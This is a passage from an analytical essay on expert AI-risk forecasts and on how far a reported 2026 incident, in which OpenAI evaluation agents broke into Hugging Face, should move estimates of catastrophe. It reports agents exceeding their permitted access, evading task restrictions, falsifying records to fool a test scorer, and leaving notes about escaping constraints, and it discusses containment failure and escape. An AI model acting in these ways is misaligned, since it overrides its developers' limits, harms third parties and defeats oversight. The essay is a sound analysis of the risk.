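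Todd's other mistake was closer to misreading the evidence. He hadn't appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. People who see only a gain of two percentage points will revise too little. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

The best evidence that experts as a group revised too slowly is that they kept underestimating AI after earlier misses had been publicised. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in September 2025 that forecasters had underestimated AI on three of the benchmarks in the table. The LEAP forecasts made that December and the following spring were also too low. The LEAP panel did not necessarily include the same people as the earlier tournament, but its members work in the field or forecast it regularly, and could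 have learned from the result. I think experts probably underreacted to some extent to evidence of AI's abilities, though starting from a mistaken prior would produce much the same pattern.

### Revisions between surveys

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in October 2023, fourteen months after an earlier survey with mostly identical questions. ChatGPT came out between the two. Zvi reports in *AI Impacts Survey* that the year by which researchers gave human-level AI an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047. Some of the difference may be due to who answered, because the survey grew from about 700 people to 2,778 and drew on six publication venues instead of two. AI has kept beating expectations since then, which suggests that the researchers were catching up rather than overreacting, even though a 13-year shift in fourteen months looks sharp.

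LEAP avoids the problem of changing samples by surveying the same people again. In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, respondents rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, where credit cards are a 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The eighth wave repeated the question nine months later, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

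| Group | First wave | Eighth wave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Most people barely changed their view of AI's prospects over nine months of rapid progress, with 74% staying within one point of their first answer. Another 15% rated those prospects more than a point higher, and 11% rated them more than a point lower.

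Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts (0.39 compared with 0.20), which is the right pattern if they were more surprised. In the 2022 tournament, they had given the four benchmark results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists. Superforecasters may also have read the published results of the first wave and moved towards the experts. Nobody can say whether either group moved too little, because the outcome won't be known until 2040 and everyone was reacting to much the same nine months of news.

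*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reports an even smaller change. Its forecast of when AI will take over coding at the leading companies moved only slightly earlier. The group had little to revise because it had already expected very fast progress, and Todd says events have moved 70 to 90% as quickly as in its scenario.

The wording of a question can also mislead readers about what experts believe. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that one LEAP question asked panelists to predict other people's judgments, but the institute presented the answers as probabilities of the events themselves. The institute has since revised its report. The eighth wave's question about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, similarly asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median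 expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance that it will happen by 2050. An expert who became surer about the technology but less sure of their colleagues might not change their answer.

### Estimates of harm before the Hugging Face incident

LEAP's ninth wave surveyed its panel about major risks from 19 May to 10 June 2026, shortly before the attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates of the probability that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

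This estimate is partly testable, because experts also gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives about a 15% chance of an event by then. If none has happened by the end of 2031, an expert whose views were otherwise unchanged should have lowered their estimate from 62% to about 55%. A drop of that size in a repeat survey would therefore not be evidence of complacency. The attack on Hugging Face was far too small to count as such an event.

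The other estimate is for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The panel gave separate answers for slow AI progress, where AI is only a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' overall estimates and introduces AIRO, a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast similar catastrophes.

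| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, overall, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' figures suggest that even a large correction about the speed of AI progress would justify only a modest increase in an expert's estimate of catastrophe, unless the expert also learned something about how dangerous fast progress is. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, an overall estimate of a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress. An expert who realised they had underestimated the speed of progress, and doubled the chance of rapid progress to 50%, should raise their estimate of catastrophe from 2% to 3%. This calculation is rough, because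 medians don't combine like one person's probabilities and progress could also be moderate.

We also can't use accuracy on short-term questions to decide whose estimates of catastrophe to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Someone who was right about the Mathematical Olympiad could still put the risk of extinction far too high or far too low.

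### The search for a reading after July

No later LEAP wave with published results has repeated the risk questions. The tenth wave ran from 16 June to 7 July, ending two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. It was about benefits, as is clear from the title of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

The second row of the table comes from human experts and the fourth from AI models, which nobody had surveyed in May. The threefold difference between their estimates of the risk by 2050 therefore doesn't show that estimated risk rose over the summer. The models' estimates also differ more from one another than from the experts'. For 2050, GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5% and Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5%, which is below the experts' median.

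The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) may become useful for measuring how forecasts change. It says that its models make new forecasts every week, which would take a human panel years to match. But the dashboard uses the highest-scoring models available, so a new release can change its forecasts without any news about risk. Also, a question that starts at 6% should produce a total movement of only about 0.056 over its lifetime, so it would take more than 50 unrelated questions to reach the total of 3 that Augenblick and Rabin recommend for their test. Good forecasting on ordinary questions may not carry over to catastrophes either. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that it is not yet known how quickly this success fades on other kinds.

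Fourteen forecasters gave a 7% chance on the Metaculus question *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"...*, which is about whether the agents in the attack copied any of OpenAI's models. The forecast covers only one detail of the incident, and there is no earlier forecast to compare it with. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a November survey of AI researchers that also has no earlier reading. More than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but this measures support for action rather than estimates of the probability of harm.

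### What experts said about their own views

Repeated surveys are lacking, but there are many personal statements. Some describe a change of feeling, as when Sam Altman spoke of the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". According to Astral Codex Ten, Altman also said that OpenAI had paused training afterwards. Giving up training time is better evidence of a changed mind than a remark, but a company might pause to repair its systems without thinking catastrophe any more likely than before. In the same post's paraphrase, Yudkowsky usually answers that he has imagined such events too many times for them to affect him.

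Other statements give an estimate without saying whether it has changed. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, and complains that people who can't keep track of all the considerations "just make up a number". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". Neither figure is evidence that estimates rose after July. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers who work on existential risk had given a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100. High estimates were common in that field well before the attack, and newspapers became more interested in them afterwards.

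*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is the most explicit account of a changed mind, but it doesn't contain a revision that can be tested. The writer says their earlier estimate of 5 to 15% was based on "vibes" and gives no new figure. They now see loss of control as the default but think society will more likely than not avoid it, so their new estimate could still be below 50%. A reader who replied reported the same change of feeling but attributed it to a METR report about Anthropic.

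Some testimony points to years of underreaction. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July open letter from employees of AI companies, Stephanie Chan writes that she is "surprised again and again" by the speed of progress, however often she updates her predictions. This fits the forecasting record better than any of the statements about the attack do. If progress was always faster than she predicted, she could have corrected for this by raising each new forecast a little further than seemed right. But her comment is about AI's abilities, where she could see her mistakes and revise her predictions, which nobody could do after human extinction.

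Statements like these can't show the average error, because people who change their minds are more likely to write about it. If half of a group of experts raise their estimates by 5 points after an incident and the other half lower theirs by 5, the average doesn't change. But if those who became more worried are five times as likely to say so in public, the group's public statements will show an average rise of 3.3 points. Collecting more statements won't help, because they will be biased in the same way. Even an accurate average of how far experts moved wouldn't show how far they should have moved.

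### Tests that researchers have run, and those still missing

Scoring forecasts against results is the only one of the available methods that anyone seems to have applied to AI in particular.

| Test | Applied to AI forecasts? | Result, or what stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing forecasts with outcomes | Yes, for abilities and economic effects | Forecasts of ability were mostly too low; forecasts of growth and jobs have held up |
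| Comparing the calibration of early and late forecasts (Lewis) | No | Needs several forecasts from each person on many questions with known answers |
| Regression of errors on revisions | No | The question LEAP repeated in its eighth wave has no answer until 2040 |
| Momentum in revisions (Nordhaus) | Only on Metaculus questions of all kinds | Reversals on small questions, probably from noise; perhaps slight momentum on large ones |
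| Excess movement (Augenblick and Rabin) | No | Forecasts of catastrophe move too little, and on too few separate events |

Benchmarks now give results quickly, so the regression could be run on forecasts of AI's abilities within a year or two if LEAP asked the same people for the same benchmark forecast several times before the result was known. For catastrophe, the most useful step would be to put the ninth wave's questions again to the people who answered them in May and June. LEAP is a three-year survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, so there is still time. The answers would show how far several hundred informed people moved after the summer of 2026, and whether those who had been least worried moved the most. Judging whether they moved too far would still require an estimate of how strong the evidence was.

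## How far should one incident move an estimate of AI risk?

An incident like the attack on Hugging Face could justify doubling an estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, or barely changing it. The right change depends on what a person already believed about AI companies' ability to contain their systems, and on how likely they think containment failures are to lead to catastrophe. Nobody can look up either number, but worked examples can show which disagreements affect the estimate most.

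### The case against learning from dramatic events

In early 2024, Scott Alexander argued that people should usually learn little from a single dramatic event, even a very important one. His main example was whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a laboratory leak causing a pandemic in any decade is equally likely to be 33% or 10%.

| What the first decade brings | Probability of the 33% theory | Chance of a leak pandemic in the next decade |
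|---|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | 50% | 21.5% |
| A leak pandemic | 77% | 27.7% |
| No leak pandemic | 43% | 19.8% |

Alexander reasoned that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at a 27.7% risk should probably want to ban it at 19.8% too. Whether COVID came from a lab should therefore make little difference to them.

The forecast moves only about 6 points after a leak because leaks are fairly common under both theories. If the chance under the second theory were 1% a decade, the forecast would start at 17%, and a leak would raise it to 32%. Alexander's conclusion is right for people who had thought about the risk and settled on a narrow range, but many people had done neither.

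He made a similar argument about the 11 September 2001 attacks. Someone who had studied past terrorism could have expected an enormous attack about once in 50 years, prepared for it, and kept the same beliefs when it came. Some of his readers objected that a successful attack can inspire imitators, and that tighter security may explain why attacks did not become more common afterwards. Both objections are to the assumption that attacks are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that assumption is even worse for AI.

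Alexander's most persuasive example came from effective altruism, a movement he belongs to that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had been one of the movement's main donors, and after FTX collapsed, people told the movement to have strong boards and to denounce deceptive chief executives early. After OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman, people told the movement nearly the opposite. Someone who learns as much as possible from each failure will alternate between the two mistakes.

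He also allowed several exceptions. A large change can be right if:

- the person had thought the event almost impossible;
- the event exposes a flaw in how they understood the problem;
- one case reveals how something works, as when a spouse is unfaithful at the first opportunity;
- the event reminds them to take account of years of evidence they had neglected.

Separately, he thought that dramatic events can help people coordinate even when they teach nothing new.

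These exceptions cover much of what happened in July 2026. Greenblatt reports that 533 agents were active on the message board during the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. That resembles the case of the unfaithful spouse, because it shows what these models tended to do when they had the chance. But nearly all the agents were copies of two models and were reading one another's messages, so their behavior isn't equivalent to 533 separate tests.

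In *How Not To Think Like A Bayesian Rationalist*, Briggs raised a more fundamental objection to Alexander's calculation. Most people asked in 2019 about the chance of a laboratory leak would have replied "How would I know?", so they had no prior to update. The evidence about COVID's origin also arrived gradually, and it changed what people meant by a "lab leak" and which earlier evidence they trusted. Bayes' rule works only if the hypothesis stays the same throughout.

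This is a good reason to distrust exact figures, and the same problem arises with AI. "Losing control" of an AI could mean that it breaks the rules during a test, or that it leaves its makers' servers and evades capture. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI policy writer Samuel Hammond counts only the second as a true rogue AI. The July attack showed that the first can happen, but someone who had never separated the two might think it showed that both can.

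But Briggs offers no other way to work out how far to move an estimate. He also writes that the people of Nagasaki could explain how much one extra data point matters, which confuses harm with information. The Nagasaki bomb did terrible harm, but it was weak evidence about whether such bombs worked because it fell three days after the Hiroshima bomb.

### Cowen and Alexander on the July attack

Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution that the attack was a reason for more worry because it came early and was dramatic. An early incident is evidence that AI systems are gaining dangerous abilities sooner than expected. It should raise the estimated probability of catastrophe by 2040 more than the estimated probability of catastrophe at any time, since some of the danger may just be arriving earlier. Drama is not itself evidence, but the details that made the attack dramatic, such as hundreds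 of agents working together, may be.

The economist Joshua Gans had argued that society should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. After reading the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, Gans (2026) concluded in *It's worse* that the evidence had arrived "much faster than I imagined". He had said in advance that evidence would change his mind, and a detailed account of how the agents behaved did so.

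Hugging Face's account of the defence supports Alexander's objection that the Chinese model Cowen had praised merely read the records afterwards. The company used the model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, after commercial models had refused to process the attack code. Alexander also wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the attackers had "succeeded completely".

But the defence deserves some credit that Alexander left out. According to Hugging Face, a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion, and the company then removed the intruders and rebuilt the affected machines. It's doubtful that this stopped the attack, because Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Greenblatt says many agents' runs had already ended by the morning of Sunday 12 July, and activity against the company was falling. The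 agents had also found little that would help them fool the test's scorer, so Alexander was wrong to write that they got everything they wanted. Cowen's point still gives only a slight reason to worry less.

His other reason for less worry was that "absolutely no one was harmed". The harm was small, but not zero. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) later listed five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some source-code repositories among the things the agents reached. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped.

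Alexander thought a mild first case was no comfort. He compared it to a slight cough that is the first symptom of cancer, and to a first bomb at Pearl Harbor that happens to kill nobody. A first AI incident could likewise be mild because the problem is at an early stage, as with the cough, or by luck, with many more incidents to come, as with the bomb.

An incident that does little harm can still be evidence about AI risk. Suppose 30% of first incidents would do serious damage if AI is heading for catastrophe, and 10% would if it isn't. A first incident that does no serious damage then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, which would lower an estimate of 10% to 8%. Ten independent incidents of this kind would lower the original 10% to 0.9%. Cowen's argument is therefore weak after one incident and could become strong after many, provided that later systems are no more dangerous than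 earlier ones. If each new model is more capable, one would also expect a run of mild incidents before a severe one.

The argument also works only if the agents had some reason to do damage. In July they were mostly trying to find out how a test was scored, and wrecking Hugging Face would not have helped. They were therefore likely to behave harmlessly whether or not they would have hurt people to complete a task. Alexander more usefully asked whether they would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers.

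Alexander accepted in the same reply that people who had doubted that a danger was real could be justified in changing their estimates substantially on learning that it was. But he had thought it only "just barely" plausible that AI would not go rogue in this way. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took a similar position in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026).

### A model with two hypotheses

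A small model can show how the same attack should affect people with different starting points. Let the hypothesis be that containment often fails, meaning that AI companies often lose track of what powerful systems are doing during tests. Suppose someone gives this a probability of 30%. They think an incident like July's has a 50% chance of happening in a given year if the hypothesis is true, and a 5% chance if it is false. After the incident, the probability that containment often fails should be

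(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 81%

To get from there to catastrophe, the person needs two more numbers. Suppose they put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if containment often fails and 2% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate is then

before: 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 2% = 4.4%

after: 0.81 × 10% + 0.19 × 2% = 8.5%

The incident is ten times as likely when containment often fails as when it doesn't, but only about twice as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't. It is much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe because, even on this person's own figures, frequent containment failures usually don't lead to one.

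The result depends heavily on the starting belief about containment:

| Containment often fails, before | Containment often fails, after | Risk of catastrophe, before | Risk of catastrophe, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 81% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| 90% | 99% | 9.2% | 9.9% |

The largest possible rise with these figures is 4.2 points, for someone who starts at 24%. Alexander and Toner are presumably closer to the bottom row, where people have almost nothing left to learn from an incident.

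The top row assumes that a firm sceptic gave the incident a 5% chance, which is probably too high. If they had thought it practically impossible, at 0.1%, the likelihood ratio would be 500. Their belief that containment often fails should then rise from 1% to 83%, and their estimate of catastrophe from 2.1% to 8.7%. This is Alexander's exception for events that someone had considered almost impossible. It may apply to the Forum writer who had scoffed at the idea of an AI breaking out of an evaluation.

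The 5% figure is the easiest to dispute because it has to cover every other explanation of the attack. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted the agents, and that the early panic came from uncritically accepting the AI industry's stories about how powerful its systems are. If careless testing at one company could easily have produced the attack, the 5% might become 20%. The same person's estimates would then rise from 30% to 52% on containment and from 4.4% to 6.1% on catastrophe.

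Higgins also denies that "cheating" and "hacking" are the right words, but that is hard to reconcile with the records. METR and Redwood found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. Carelessness at a leading company also does not count entirely against the hypothesis, because such carelessness, if common, is one of the main ways containment fails.

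### The link from escape to catastrophe

Even very strong evidence about containment can't raise this person's estimate of catastrophe above 10%, because that is the risk they would assign if they were certain that containment often fails. The next table changes only the 10% figure and keeps the 30% prior and the evidence from July.

| Risk if containment often fails | Risk if it doesn't | Overall risk before July | Overall risk after July |
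|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 2% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| 50% | 2% | 16.4% | 40.9% |

People in the first and last rows agree completely about how much the attack revealed about containment, yet one should barely change their estimate of AI risk and the other should change it by more than 24 points. Arguing about the attack probably wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about what happens after an escape.

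Fernández-Macías (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, gives a reason to think the link is weak. He describes the attack as obedience rather than rebellion, since the agents broke out to serve a goal that people had assigned. *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* presents the same fact as somewhat reassuring, because the system was trying to cheat on a test and had no plan to take over the world.

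Alexander answers that AI safety researchers had always expected misalignment to look like this. In their best-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips destroys the world to make more of them, and it too is pursuing the goal it was given. "Obedience" also overstates how closely the agents followed instructions in July. Each agent was told to use one particular weakness and warned that any other method would fail, but the agents went to enormous lengths to get around this restriction.

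Both sides are partly right. The attack is evidence that AI systems will ignore their makers' rules to complete a task, but little or no evidence that they want power for its own sake. It should therefore raise the risk estimate of someone who expects catastrophe to come from an AI pursuing a task too single-mindedly more than that of someone who thinks catastrophe would take an AI with ambitions of its own.

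Nobody has good data on the link, so people's estimates of it depend mostly on their initial estimates. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* compares AI with climate change, which researchers can study using historical records and tested models. For AI, they have rough analogies, ambiguous concepts such as "intelligence", and observations of systems that may be very unlike later ones. The post suggests that some people start near 50% and look for evidence that would lower their estimate, while others start low and expect other people to make the case for a higher one.

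The post illustrates this with two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being a type that pays out. One has a model number, so a player can look it up and will probably learn that it never pays. The other has no markings, so its chance stays at 10%. The player should end up more hopeful about the unmarked machine, despite having no new evidence that it pays. Similarly, people can reasonably stay more worried about AI than about a better understood danger because they have no way to rule out the danger from AI. The July attack did little to change this, since it provided information about escapes but hardly any about what would follow a serious one.

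Large changes therefore need either a strong link or much stronger evidence. Society Speaks' *The Hugging Face hack* (2026) includes the opening of a later column by Cowen, who quotes a commentator worried about a "full-blown AI takeover within months". Someone who had thought this 1% likely would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 50%, whereas the ratio for catastrophe in the model above is 2.

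### The chance of hearing about it

People update on reports, so the calculation should use the probability of hearing about an incident. Suppose 40% of incidents become public, whether or not containment often fails. The chance of hearing about one in a given year is then 20% if containment often fails and 2% if it doesn't. The ratio is still 10, so a report should move the estimate as much as it would if every incident became public.

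A year known to be free of incidents would lower the person's estimate of the probability that containment often fails from 30% to 18%, but a year without reported incidents should lower it only to 26%.

A report is also weaker evidence if incidents are less likely to become public when containment often fails. Companies that contain their systems badly may also be worse at noticing incidents, or more inclined to hide them. If 20% of incidents become public when containment often fails and 60% when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio for a report falls to 3.3. The estimated probability of catastrophe would then rise to 6.7% instead of 8.5%.

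*Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* considers it lucky that the July attack came to light, which happened partly because Hugging Face went public and OpenAI probably felt forced to follow. Alexander likewise wondered how many similar cases nobody had heard of. A reader of his 2024 essay had described a shop that believes, based on its daily stock count, that it loses $200 a day to theft. If the shop catches a thief who has taken $500 without affecting the count, it learns that the count doesn't work and that its true losses could be many times larger.

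OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing, which is also a reason to distrust any earlier estimate based on how few incidents companies had reported.

How far one failure should move an estimate also depends on how many tests companies run. Suppose containment fails in one large test out of 100 if the worrying theory is true, and in one out of 1,000 if the reassuring theory is true. If companies run ten such tests a year, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6% under the worrying theory and 1% under the reassuring one, so a failure is strong evidence for the worrying theory. If they run 500, the chances are 99% and 39%, so at least one failure is only 2.5 times as likely under the worrying theory. With that much testing, the number of failures is far more informative than the fact that at least one occurred.

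### Incidents that turn up together

Three independent incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would move someone's estimate on containment from 30% to 99.8%. People following the news in summer 2026 could easily have thought they were seeing several independent incidents. Jacen (2026) discussed the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures side by side in *Regarding Hugging Face, OpenAI, and Anthropic*, with the sensible proviso "Assuming OpenAI and Anthropic are telling the truth".

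But Anthropic found its three intrusions because it searched its old test runs after the July attack. A company that searches a very large number of runs will probably find something whether or not containment often fails, so the useful evidence is how the number found compares with the number expected. Suppose someone expected such a search to find about six cases if containment often fails and about two if it doesn't. Finding three would be roughly half as likely in the first case as in the second. If the July attack had raised this person's probability that containment often fails to 81%, the three new incidents should bring it back down to 68% and lower their estimated probability of catastrophe from 8.5% to 7.4%.

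Those expected numbers are invented. Someone who had expected the search to find nothing should revise their estimate in the opposite direction. People have to decide what they expect before they see the result, and few can have done so in July.

Reports can also count one incident as several. OpenAI said that during the Hugging Face attack its models had used exposed passwords or keys to get into four accounts on four other services. According to Astral Codex Ten, this led to claims that OpenAI had hacked four companies. The additional break-ins are evidence of how far the agents would go, but they add almost no evidence about how often such attacks occur, because the same agents carried them all out as part of the same effort.

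### Near misses

A near miss is evidence that dangerous events happen and also that something stopped this one from becoming worse. For an AI that escapes a test, the yearly risk can be written as

risk = escapes per year × chance that an escape becomes a catastrophe

Suppose someone expects one escape every ten years and thinks one in ten would become a catastrophe, so they put the risk at 1% a year. Then an escape happens and ends harmlessly. They might double their estimate to one escape every five years. They should also lower their estimate of the chance that an escape becomes a catastrophe, but only from 1 in 10 to 1 in 11 if they treat their starting belief as worth ten past cases, as in the flood model. The new risk is 1.8% a year, compared with 2% if they had ignored the harmless ending.

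After ten harmless escapes, the chance that the next one causes a catastrophe would fall to 1 in 20. An engineer who had seen many near misses could therefore reasonably think both that accidents are common and that the last line of defence is good.

The end of an attack is evidence of strong defences only if the defences stopped it. If an inner door stops a burglar, the owner learns that the door is strong, but if the burglar leaves because it is time to go home, the owner learns nothing about the door. The July attack on Hugging Face seems to have faded mainly because agents reached the end of their runs and weren't finding what they needed. Dubach adds that the absence of an unauthorised software change doesn't prove that the agents lacked the access to make one.

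Even the end of a run may be a weak barrier. In an article that Alexander quotes, Reuters reported that one agent had left notes in OpenAI's systems, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. If later agents can continue where earlier ones stopped, the July attack is less reassuring as a near miss than its mild outcome suggests.

### Quiet months and new models

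A quiet month should lower an estimate slightly. In the model, an incident has a 50% chance of happening within a year if containment often fails and a 5% chance if it doesn't. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, a quiet month has a likelihood ratio of 0.95. After the July attack, a quiet month would lower the person's estimate that containment often fails from 81% to 80%, a change too small for most people to notice or for a survey to detect.

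It would take about three and a half quiet years to cancel the effect of one incident, or more than eleven if only 40% of incidents become public. People who were alarmed in July 2026 but feel calm again by Christmas have therefore probably lowered their estimates too soon, unless they have learned something else in the meantime. It would also be a mistake to treat the quiet as meaningless, because a decade without incidents should leave them a good deal less worried.

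These calculations hold only if next year's systems are like this year's. Companies keep replacing their models and changing their safeguards, so evidence about containment goes out of date. Suppose each new generation brings a 20% chance that what people learned about the previous one no longer applies, in which case they should return to their original estimate of 30%. The probability that containment often fails would then fall from 81% after the attack to 71% for the next generation and 47% for the fifth. This decline is reasonable, but to an observer it would look much like people forgetting the attack.

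Evidence of safety goes out of date at the same rate, so several years without an incident in old models are weak evidence about a new one. The return to 30% is also a simplifying assumption. If newer models are better at finding ways out, the person should return to a higher figure, and their estimate could rise from one generation of models to the next without any incident.

Repairs after the attack should lower estimates of risk over the next few months, because they make an exact repeat less likely. They matter less for long-run estimates unless they also address whatever disposed the agents to attack.

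### What would justify a large change

Evidence about how likely escapes are to lead to catastrophe would move the estimate most. In the model, someone who has already accounted for July puts the risk at 8.5%. If new evidence raised the risk of catastrophe given frequent containment failures from 10% to 50%, their estimate would rise to 41%. Further escapes of the same kind could not raise it above 10%.

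The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks an investigation should establish, including whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether it tried to deceive people, which training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedy would work. METR staff's investigation with Redwood covered the agents' concealment, but its scope excluded whether they would have done worse and where the behaviour came from.

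Agents that resisted being switched off, or kept acting after their task was over, would justify a large rise in the estimate of AI risk. The goal of completing a task would explain such behavior much less well than it explains what happened in July. Deception aimed at people would also be stronger evidence than July's falsified records, since in the cases METR and Redwood saw, the target was an automated scorer.

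People should also be alarmed if a random sample of runs from several companies showed released models, with their normal training and safeguards, frequently attacking outsiders. This would rule out most of the milder explanations: a careless company, an unusual research model, missing safeguards, or a search aimed at finding bad behavior. It would be even worse if a model did the same thing after its developer had removed the supposed cause, because evidence about one generation of models would then apply to the next.

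Some findings could also justify a large fall in the estimate. Investigators might trace the July behaviour to a few badly designed training tasks and find that it disappears in models trained without them. Or agents from several generations of models might repeatedly pass up an easy but harmful way to complete a task, in conditions they couldn't distinguish from real use. That would be the evidence from low harm that Cowen was looking for.

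For someone who has already taken the July attack into account, the following should change very little:

- a new estimate of how many agents took part;
- another break-in by the same agents during the same days;
- a few more cases from a search that was expected to find about that many;
- a harmless outcome when the agents had nothing to gain from doing harm;
- one quiet month;
- a famous person's alarm about facts that were already public.

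## What should people and institutions do when a warning shot comes?

An incident that barely changes someone's estimate of AI risk can still be a good reason for them to act differently. Many decisions are all or nothing, such as whether a company pauses a training run, so a change of one percentage point in the estimate can be enough to change the decision.

### Small changes of belief and large changes of action

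A precaution is worth taking when the harm it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost. This sets a threshold for the probability of the harm:

threshold = cost of the precaution / (share of the risk it removes × size of the loss)

Suppose a pause in training would cost an AI company $3 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would do $500 billion of damage. The pause is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 3 / (0.1 × 500), or 6%. In the model of the July attack, one person's estimate of that probability rose from 4.4% to 8.5%, which raises the damage the pause should prevent on average from $2.2 billion to $4.25 billion. This rise of about 4 points is enough to justify the pause, while someone whose estimate went from 10% to 40% should have already supported it at 10%.

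A mistake close to the threshold matters little. At 5.9% or 6.1%, pausing and carrying on have almost the same expected value, so people needn't worry about a tenth of a percentage point.

Even a low estimate of the risk may justify action when the harm is irreversible, because a company can restart a training run that it paused needlessly, but nobody can undo an extinction. This was just as true before the attack, so it doesn't explain why anyone who wouldn't have acted in June should act in August.

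The threshold also depends on what others will do. If the company pauses alone and its competitors carry on, the pause might remove 1% of the risk, and the threshold rises to 60%. If all the leading companies pause together, the pause might remove 10% of the risk and cost each company $1 billion, because none of them loses customers to the others, and the threshold falls to 2%. Someone whose estimate is 4.4% should oppose the lone pause and support the joint one, even if the attack taught them nothing about the danger.

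### Dramatic events as occasions to coordinate

Scott Alexander made a similar point in Astral Codex Ten in 2024. He advised against learning from dramatic events because they matter little as evidence, but his main exception was that they matter a great deal for coordination. His example was the film producer Harvey Weinstein. People in Hollywood already knew that abuse was common there, and many knew about Weinstein in particular. The public allegations gave everyone who wanted to act a reason to expect support from others.

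Game theorists call this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose each of four AI companies gains 10 if all four slow down, loses 5 if it slows down and any of the others doesn't, and gets nothing if it carries on. A company should slow down if it thinks the chance that all three others will do so is above one in three. If it thinks each of the others has an independent 60% chance of slowing down, the chance that all three will is 22%, so it should carry on. At 75% each, the chance is 42%, so it should slow down. All four companies could therefore change course because they trust one another moderately more, even if their estimates of the risk stay the same.

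Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harder problem. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does best by racing ahead while the others slow down. Knowing that the others are willing to slow down therefore isn't enough, and the companies need someone to enforce a deal. How much a public statement can achieve depends largely on which of these two situations the companies face.

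The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, was the clearest attempt at coordination after the attack. It requested tools for use only if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, thought its main purpose was to create common knowledge that the American companies might each stop if the others did. He thought an agreement with China would be much harder because it would need a treaty and technology to verify compliance. Astral Codex Ten added that the letter showed everyone at these companies that their bosses approved of supporting a slowdown.

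It isn't clear that the attack caused the letter. Several organisations had been working towards something like it for a long time, and the attack may only have provided the occasion. Nate Soares called the letter too little, too late.

### What OpenAI did

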